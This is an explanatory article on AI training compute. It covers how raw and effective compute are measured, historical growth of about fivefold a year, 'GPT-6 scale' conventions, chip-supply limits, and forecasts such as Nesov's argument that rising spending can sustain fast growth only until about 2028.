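# How fast AI training compute will grow: the next few years compared with later years

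## What do "effective training compute" and "GPT-6 scale" mean?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the leading models, it has grown several-fold a year since the early 2010s, largely because companies have spent more on each training run. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so forecasters use compute to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Many expect the fast growth to last a few more years and then slow sharply, because spending cannot keep multiplying. They disagree about how sharp the slowdown will be and how it would affect when AI can do most human work.

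Two forecasters who both write "GPT-6" may mean training runs that differ tenfold in size, depending on whether they count arithmetic operations, money spent or the gains from better methods.

### Raw training compute

Forecasters measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOP per second is a different unit, used for chip speed.) Forecasters write 2e25 for a 2 followed by 25 zeros. They also count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so 2e29 FLOP is four OOMs more than 2e25.

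When a developer does not publish the number of FLOP used to train a model, outsiders can estimate it from the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule, written as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3e23 FLOP.

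The hardware used to train GPT-4 gives an independent estimate of its training compute. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1e14 FLOP per second. At that speed, 25,000 of them would perform 6.4e25 FLOP in 95 days. Large training runs reach only a fraction of the peak speed. If the fraction was a third, the total was about 2e25 FLOP, the usual estimate for GPT-4.

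That total can cover more than one kind of training. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, a model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in all later training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to get more out of later training by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. A model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training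 with these techniques could therefore perform as well as one given $200 million and $2 million without them.

Raw training compute includes both stages of the final run but not the experiments before it. The total is less clear when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, because the large model's own training arguably belongs in the smaller one's total.

### Effective training compute

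The reasoning techniques show why raw compute is an incomplete measure: two models can use the same number of FLOP and differ greatly in ability because one developer had better methods. Effective training compute corrects for this with a multiplier:

E = C × A

Here C is raw training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. If this year's methods need 1e25 FLOP to reach the performance that took 3e25 FLOP in the reference year, then A is 3, and a run of 1e25 FLOP this year has an effective compute of 3e25 FLOP.

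*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020), contains an early estimate of growth in effective compute. They retrained a series of image-recognition networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less. For 2012 to 2018, they multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain by the 300,000-fold growth in the raw compute of the largest experiments, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This is an estimate of how much more compute it would have taken to reach the abilities of 2018 only by enlarging the models of 2012. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative.

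For language models, Ho and colleagues build the multiplier up from two kinds of saving. Better methods let a model of N parameters perform like a larger one, of N·e^(at) parameters, where t is the number of years since the reference year and a is a rate of progress. In the same way D tokens of data do the work of D·e^(bt) tokens. Putting both into the rule for training compute gives

E = 6 × N·e^(at) × D·e^(bt) = C × e^((a+b)t)

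and so A = e^((a+b)t). From 231 language models they estimated that A doubles every 8.4 months or so, which is 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the doubling time.

In practice, A is not the single number for any given date that this assumes. The forecaster Thomas Larsen points out that it depends on the test used to measure it. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step raises A when the test is performance on many tasks, but not when it is predicting text. He also complains that companies have written effective compute into their safety policies without specifying the baseline or model size.

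How much compute a new method saves can depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) replaces the fixed multiplier with a function f(C). The new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old one run with compute C. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives figures from that paper's comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, to 1e23 FLOP, gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. If the pattern holds, a developer who only trains bigger models, without inventing anything, will still appear to make algorithmic progress.

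Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, lowers the compute that the small model needs, often dramatically. But it does not by itself let a developer exceed what the large model could already do. A high value of A for small models is therefore weak evidence about the frontier.

Effective compute is still a useful concept. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulation, rates it as a better guide to a model's risks than raw compute, but harder to measure. Raw compute suits a fixed milestone because people should be able to check whether it has been reached, while effective compute is more natural for forecasting how fast abilities will improve.

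### Growth rates and waiting times

Because effective compute is a product, its yearly growth factors multiply. If raw compute grows fourfold a year and the algorithmic gain threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Were raw compute to slow to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms kept their pace, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold. (Whether algorithms would keep their pace is another matter.)

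The time needed for a given increase follows from the growth factor. Something that grows g-fold a year has grown by g^t after t years. Setting this equal to the desired increase M and taking logarithms gives

t = ln M / ln g

At tenfold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 / ln 10 = 2 years. At fivefold, it takes 2.9 years. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a model 100 times larger every two years was unrealistic because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold a year, but that one every three years might be feasible.

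For a ten-thousandfold increase, the times double to 4 years and 5.7 years. At 1.5-fold growth a year, it would take almost 23 years. A slowdown to that rate partway through would delay a large milestone by a decade or more, so when the slowdown happens matters a lot to forecasters.

### GPT generations as a unit

OpenAI's early GPT models grew by such a consistent amount with each numbered version that people began to use "a GPT" as a unit of progress, though they disagree about how large that unit is.

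The most common convention is that each whole-number GPT generation uses 100 times the raw compute of the previous one. Epoch AI gives this as OpenAI's historical pattern up to GPT-4, though the estimates above put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 closer to 60. GPT-4.5 fits the pattern well. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) includes notes by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who put the model's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. That matches a half-step, since two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. Starting from GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP, this convention puts GPT-5 scale at 2e27 FLOP and GPT-6 scale at 2e29 FLOP.

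Other forecasters define a generation as about a 500-fold increase in effective compute. This may require less raw compute than the raw convention does, because better algorithms supply part of the increase. Two such generations after GPT-4 amount to a 250,000-fold rise in effective compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, five years of progress contribute a factor of 243, and raw compute has to rise only about a thousandfold, to 2e28 FLOP. That is a tenth of what the raw convention requires. The raw compute needed keeps falling as algorithms improve, so "GPT-6" doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of it under this convention.

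GPT-6 scale can also be defined by cost. In a 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the training cost at $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4, and used a very unreliable estimate of $2.5 billion for GPT-5. He settled on a 30-fold increase per generation, which put GPT-6 at $75 billion. He then applied the same factor to computing power and electricity, which is rough because chips get cheaper and more efficient over time. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, cost rose 25-fold on his figures, while raw compute rose about 60-fold.

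From here on, "GPT-6 scale" means a training run that uses about 2e29 FLOP of raw compute, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. The chips that trained GPT-4 would take about 2,600 years to complete it.

Product names don't indicate any of these quantities. Alexander warned in 2024 that OpenAI might give the name GPT-6 to a model less than a full generation ahead. The numbering stopped matching compute even sooner, with GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led the capability index on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page in September 2026, takes its name from the product series, not from any of the three conventions.

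### The dialogue of November 2023

*AI Timelines* shaped much of how people now compare near-term growth in compute with later growth. This three-hour written conversation appeared on the forum LessWrong on 10 November 2023. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, brought together three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on forecasting AI. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and had written an influential report that used trends in compute to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch.

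Habryka asked Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This served as a working definition of transformative AI, which other writers define as AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Each gave a median answer, the date by which they thought this was as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo's was 4 years away (roughly 2027), Cotra's 13 years (2036) and Erdil's 40 years (2063). Habryka also asked when the energy consumption of humanity or its descendants would reach 1,000 times its present level, but most of the discussion was about jobs.

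Cotra and Kokotajlo both estimated how much training compute transformative AI would require, treated better algorithms as a reduction in that requirement, and then estimated when developers would have enough. Erdil gave about even odds that this kind of model captured most of what matters. If it did, he said, he would more or less agree with Cotra about the jobs. His median was much later because he thought the whole approach might be missing something.

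Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether transformative AI would come before or after companies exhausted the "compute overhang", the room to scale up quickly by spending more on computing that industry can already supply. They also disagreed about the size of the gap between GPT-4 and an AI able to work as a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed. Kokotajlo did not believe the gap was ten years and four orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute. Cotra replied that four OOMs was "less than two GPTs", and so less than GPT-6, which implies that she counted each generation as slightly more than a factor of 100. A gap of that size seemed about right to her because she had repeatedly misjudged since 2020 how well impressive lab results would turn into economic value.

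## How fast has training compute grown up to now?

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of running estimates last updated on 5 November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen about 10,000-fold over the period. The 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold a year. That range is wide for a forecaster, because four more years of growth would mean a 256-fold increase at the low end and almost 1,300-fold at the high end.

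### Which models count

The estimates come from a database of more than 3,700 models. In an analysis of releases up to May 2024, Epoch AI measured growth in two overlapping groups, notable models and frontier models. Notable models have a highly cited paper, a record result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or many users. Frontier models ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. GPT-3 therefore counts as a frontier model of 2020, although many later models are far larger.

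| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Frontier models after the slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |

Epoch AI sums these up as four- to fivefold growth a year. Training compute for individual companies' largest models grew at similar rates, about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta. The newer fivefold figure covers only the five largest language models at any time.

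To check these rates, the researchers projected training compute forward from GPT-3 in May 2020. Fourfold growth a year gives 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and 4e25 by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Fivefold growth gives 3e25 and 8e25. The researchers' estimates for the two models, 2e25 and 5e25, fall between these predictions.

The check is somewhat generous because the rates come partly from the same models. Data from before GPT-3 alone give growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models. Those rates put the largest model of December 2023 between about 2e25 and 3e26 FLOP. The actual figure is in that range, but the range is too wide to be much use for planning.

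### The slowdown around 2018

Training compute for frontier models grew faster in the early 2010s than it has since. Epoch AI found that a curve with a bend outperformed a steady exponential in all 1,000 resampled versions of the data. The bend falls around 2018, though the 80% confidence interval runs from October 2016 to August 2019.

The growth rate after the bend depends on whether two outliers are included. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems from 2017, used enormous amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. The higher figure leaves them out on the grounds that they have little in common with most modern training.

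The researchers tentatively suggest that the field had a compute overhang until about 2018. Experiments were small relative to existing hardware, so developers could expand quickly once they saw that larger networks worked better. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed. If so, this was an earlier and milder case of the slowdown many forecasters expect around 2030. Growth fell from perhaps sevenfold a year to fourfold, and rising budgets kept it well above the pace at which chips improve.

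Growth in language models' training compute slowed later, once the largest of them had caught up with the overall frontier around the time of GPT-3. Language models had started far below the largest systems in other fields. Their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year on average from 2017 to 2024, but only about fivefold a year after they caught up.

### Estimating what companies do not disclose

Epoch AI's *Estimation* favours counting operations, because estimating compute from the hardware usually requires guessing the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% for large runs.

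For many leading models, developers publish too little for either method, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its researchers fit an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute they know, and read off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. They then take the median across benchmarks. When they tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The worst case in their table is DeepSeek-V2, which they estimated at 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0e24.

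This method puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's compute. Karpathy's figure of ten times GPT-4 implies 2e26 FLOP. The method also doesn't work for reasoning models, which get higher scores by doing more computation when they answer, so the list has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Epoch AI grades each estimate by how far off it might be. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". Its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because details of the hardware and training time are secondhand.

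Errors like these affect the trend less than they affect the estimate for any one model. If the last point in a six-year series is wrong by a factor of three, the annual growth factor calculated from the two endpoints changes by about 20%, and a trend fitted to many models changes less. Missing data is a more serious problem. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has little information on closed frontier models after early 2025. The fivefold trend is therefore better established for 2020 to 2024 than for the past two years.

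### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and utilisation. To see what had driven the growth, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the first three factors, using 63 frontier models released since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share of growth |
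|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

The shares compare logarithms, since the factors multiply. Together they give

1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 ≈ 3.65

This is less than the 4.17-fold growth the researchers measured directly. They attribute the difference to gaps in the data. Developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the training time for others, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. For models with data on all three quantities, the product grows 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct measurement.

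Utilisation may also have contributed to the growth. It rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with utilisation estimates, which would raise the product from 3.65 to 4.0. The researchers left it out because the data were poor and the effect was small.

Growth from longer training runs should end first. Epoch AI expects run length to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

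Faster chips can cost more, so Epoch AI measures how much computing a dollar buys. It divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the amount buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. This price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI found almost no improvement through mid-2024, then a rough doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. The overall pace is faster than an earlier estimate of 1.35-fold a year. That might reflect a lasting acceleration, but a period with only one big change of chip generation is not much evidence for one.

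The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in price-performance gives about 5.2, which is close to the measured fivefold growth even though the figures cover different periods. In orders of magnitude, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending more and a quarter from cheaper computing.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

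GPT-5, released in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, was probably the first GPT model that didn't use more training compute than its predecessor. The main reason, according to Epoch AI, is that reinforcement learning gave better returns than pretraining and had used little compute until then. At the old ratio of 100 to 1 between pretraining and later training, tripling the later training raises total compute by only 2%, while tripling the pretraining almost triples it. Epoch AI estimates that with the reasoning techniques of late 2024, tripling the later training was at least as useful as tripling the pretraining, so OpenAI could get a similar improvement with about a hundredth of the extra compute.

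OpenAI might have done even better by applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs high-quality tasks that take time to design and collect. The company was also in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

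OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 and probably more. He said it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half of the company's chips for three months, because OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

This did not mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

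How well the trend has held since GPT-4 depends on whether one tracks the largest models or the most capable ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant a 56-fold increase. The largest models stayed much closer to the trend, but they were no longer clearly the most capable. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, yet the publication Transformer reported that testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

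In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably reverse the decline. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it again would be expensive. The researchers thought that such growth could not last much more than a year. Companies had also kept building data centres while their training runs stayed modest, so they would soon have plenty of capacity for larger ones. Epoch AI cautioned that shortages of good training data and reinforcement-learning tasks might be harder to overcome than expected.

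In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### The largest known training run

According to Epoch AI's research summary, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. This is around 25 times the compute used to train GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra has probably overtaken it. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 1e27 FLOP for that model.

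The estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 is uncertain. xAI made only vague public statements, so Epoch AI started from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It estimated that training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost about $490 million. An H100 can perform about 1e15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. To reach 5e26 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to run at 57% of peak speed, which is above the typical range. xAI may have done part of the training in faster, less precise arithmetic, or the FLOP estimate may be too high. Transformer reported that outside estimates of xAI's largest training run in 2025 ranged from about 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP.

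If the Astra figure is right, the record has grown more slowly than the fivefold-a-year trend. It rose about 3,300-fold from GPT-3 to Astra in a little over six years, or roughly 3.6-fold a year. This is partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, but growth from GPT-4 to Astra was also only about threefold a year. Some company may have done a larger run without disclosing it, and a few uncertain data points cannot establish a slowdown. Still, the largest run with a public figure is already below the fivefold trend, which matters for forecasts that extrapolate fivefold growth from today.

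### Training runs and the supply of chips

The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than training compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

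Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, as Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Growth can also be uneven. For example, Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next.

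Two older estimates measure the total computing power of chips rather than new sales. The total for Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, and the total for all major designers has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After a surge in sales like the one in 2023, the total grows faster than new sales for a while. If sales then grow at a steady rate, the total's growth rate gradually approaches that rate.

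A little algebra shows how training runs can outgrow this supply:

C = W × s × T × u

A training run's compute, C, is the product of W, the computing power of all the world's AI chips; s, the share of it working on the run; T, the length of the run; and u, utilisation. If C grows fivefold a year and W grows 2.5-fold, the other three factors together have to double every year. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the share and utilisation together have to grow about 1.4-fold a year, and utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

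Astra was trained on Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Even if each chip was worth three H100s, the run would still have used only about 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

But no company can use nearly all of the world's AI chips for one training run, because it has to compete with other buyers for chips and divide its own between training, experiments and customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two companies with a combined 20% share kept growing fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold,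 their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five.

With the world's total computing power growing only 2.5-fold a year, their share would reach 100% in less than three and a half years. It would have to stop rising well before that, because Google, Meta and many smaller users need chips too. Once it stopped, their computing power could grow no faster than the world's. They could still enlarge a training run more quickly for a time, but only by taking chips away from their own customers and experiments.

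For now there is some spare capacity, partly because training runs grew so little in 2024 and 2025 while construction continued. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. That is nearly as much compute each month as Grok 4's entire training run is estimated to have used. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, so the biggest sites have been growing faster than the total supply.

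Growth of 2.5-fold a year in the computing power sold each quarter already depends on rising budgets, though chipmakers could in principle speed up. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying that 1.7-fold growth by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in price-performance gives about 2.5. If spending on chips stayed flat, the computing power sold each quarter would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

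## Why can rising spending drive fast growth for only a few years?

Without rising budgets, training compute would grow only about as fast as computing gets cheaper. Budgets have grown faster than computing prices have fallen because they started so low. A large technology company can raise its spending on a training run from $1 million to $100 million without much trouble, but the same hundredfold increase from $100 billion would take it to $10 trillion, almost a third of US GDP.

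### The compute overhang

In *AI Timelines*, Cotra said the first part of the compute overhang to run out would be companies' room to spend more on training. They had been training their models on what she called "chump change", but by November 2023 the sums were becoming real money and would soon be "really real money". She expected companies to spend tens of billions of dollars on a training run within three or four years, and gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 99% of remote jobs by then.

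She thought progress after that would still depend mostly on compute but would be slower. A company can buy a few thousand chips out of existing production, but companies that want millions more each year need new data centres, new fabs (chip factories) and eventually new plants to make equipment for the fabs. Erdil expected a similar limit. In his median scenario, training runs would reach 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP in 5 to 10 years before supply constrained them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in 2024.

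Steve Newman explains where the overhang came from in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Second Thoughts. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the chip industry was already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games. These chips do the same kind of arithmetic as AI training, and fabs can easily switch to new designs, so AI companies could expand for years by taking over existing capacity. Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That is probably too high, since he also says capacity doubles every seven months, which would give about 170-fold.

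### What the trend would cost

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) adds dates and prices to the argument by comparing the largest training systems of 2022, 2024 and 2026 and extending the trend. A training system here means the chips, network, buildings and power that work together on one large run.

| Year | Training system | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Cost | Training run it allows (FLOP) |
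|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2e18 | – | 2e25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1e20 | $4–5 billion | 3e26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1e21 | $22–28 billion | 4e27 |
| 2028 | on trend | 1.5e22 | $140 billion | 5e28 |
| 2030 | on trend | – | $770 billion | – |

The last column assumes that a run lasts three and a half months and reaches 40% of peak speed. The 2026 system is at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

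Peak speed rose about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. To find how much of this came from spending, Nesov calculated the cost per chip, including the network, buildings and power. An H100 cost about $45,000. A Blackwell, which is 2.5 times as fast, cost about $55,000, or about $4 million for a rack of 72. A dollar therefore bought about twice as much computing in 2026 as in 2024, an improvement of 1.42-fold a year. The cost of the whole system grew 2.35-fold a year.

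If costs kept growing at that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 system borderline plausible, but he thought the 2030 system probably couldn't be built unless AI had become much more capable by then.

Suppose that spending stops growing after the $140 billion system. From 2022 to 2028, the speed of the largest system would have risen about 2,000-fold. At 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which computing gets cheaper, another 2,000-fold increase takes

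t = ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

Repeating the growth of those six years would therefore take until about 2050. Nesov calls this 3.7 times slower, meaning that each tenfold increase takes 3.7 times as long.

The same figures partly support Cotra's forecast. The price of training systems did reach tens of billions of dollars within three years, but a single run still costs far less, because a system lasts for years and does other work between large runs. If a $25 billion system lasts four years, three and a half months of its time costs about $1.8 billion.

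### Would it really take until 2050?

Commenters on Nesov's post disputed the 22 years on several grounds. One was that Nvidia charges much more for its chips than they cost to make. If spending stopped growing, competition would probably drive these margins down, and each dollar would buy more. Nesov replied that this could cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most, which would save 2.8 years. A later comment put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, so eliminating it would save less than a year. If margins fell before 2030, they would make growth in the fast period even faster, which would increase the contrast with the slow period.

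There are other one-time gains of this sort. Nesov expected training runs to get longer once hardware and methods changed less quickly. Stretching them from three and a half months to nine, the limit that Epoch AI expects, would save almost three years. Companies could also keep their older sites and replace only the computing hardware. Nesov estimated that a system drawing 5 gigawatts (GW) of power would need $140 billion of computing hardware and $60 billion of other infrastructure. A company that replaced only the hardware every two years might slowly reach 10 GW in the 2030s, which would save about two years.

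Another commenter preferred to count silicon instead of dollars:

training compute = chip speed per unit of area × area of chips produced × share of chips in the run × length of the run

For the next three years, the commenter expected chip speed per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold a year, AI chip production 1.65-fold, and the share of chips used in one training run 1.5-fold. Together these give about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. But growth in the last two would soon slow. AI was then using only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, so AI chip production could grow quickly by displacing other products. Once AI had taken most of that capacity, its chip production could grow only as fast as TSMC built new fabs, and the share of chips used in one run would stop growing. The commenter guessed that production would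 then grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, for a total of 1.56-fold.

Nesov doubted that global chip production is a good guide to what one company can afford, but he got nearly the same rate from the dot-com bubble. The largest investment projects around the year 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If the largest AI companies of 2050 can likewise spend three times $140 billion a year, and put two years' spending into one training system, that system would cost $840 billion. This brings the date forward by five years, to 2045. He expected a slowdown around 2030 to bankrupt many AI companies, after which spending would recover from a lower level.

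The most worrying objection concerns Nesov's assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper at the old rate even if spending on them stopped growing. One commenter pointed out that better chips have required ever more research, which chip sales pay for. If sales level off, so does the research budget, and progress in chips might slow to almost nothing. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse. He had used the price-performance trend because it had lasted for decades, even though it was often hard to say in advance what would keep it going. He also noted that improvements in chipmaking take many years, so the spending of the 2020s may still be improving chips in the 2030s.

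A third commenter thought that growth of 1.4-fold a year could last until 2045. In this forecast, transistor density grows more slowly than before, and better designs, lower margins and cheaper manufacturing make up most of the difference.

The table applies the same formula to different assumptions about what happens after 2028.

| After 2028 | Growth per year | Years for another 2,000-fold | Date |
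|---|---|---|---|
| Spending is flat and chip progress slows | 1.2× | 42 | 2070 |
| Spending is flat (Nesov's original case) | 1.4× | 23 | about 2050 |
| Spending is flat and chips improve at the recent rate | 1.49× | 19 | 2047 |
| Spending grows slowly (revised case) | 1.55× | 17 | 2045 |
| Spending grows by half every year | 2.1× | 10 | 2038 |

Most of the debate in the comments was about the middle three rows, which differ by only a few years. Whether spending stops growing makes a bigger difference.

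### Can revenue keep spending growing?

Nesov assumes that AI will not have become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. The main objection is that it might have by then. If AI companies earn enough, they can pay for larger systems themselves, or at least borrow the money.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects training runs of about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, on systems that cost around $200 billion. Leading developers' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year, and at that rate it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Spending plans were already consistent with the trend until 2028. After that, Epoch AI considered investment the largest uncertainty. If models stopped improving much, companies might cut back on training and concentrate on serving existing models cheaply. But the report also cites an economic model in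 which a large enough training run can automate all work, and the best level of investment soon exceeds 10% of world output.

Epoch AI's $200 billion and Nesov's $770 billion differ almost entirely because of their growth rates. Epoch AI found that the cost of the hardware for the largest systems had grown 1.9-fold a year, compared with Nesov's 2.35-fold. Starting from $4.5 billion in 2024, the first rate gives about $210 billion in 2030 and the second about $760 billion.

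The two forecasts roughly agree about 2030, even though one expects growth to slow after 2028 and the other expects steady growth until 2030. If spending stays at $140 billion after 2028 and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, Nesov's 5e28 FLOP for 2028 becomes about 1e29 FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI gets the same figure by assuming that the trend continues.

Revenue has since grown faster than almost anyone expected. Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. By 31 October it was about $81 billion, according to a company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was near $50 billion in October, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Erdil's median scenario from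 2023 had individual AI companies earning about $30 billion a year after ten years, a rate Anthropic passed in less than three.

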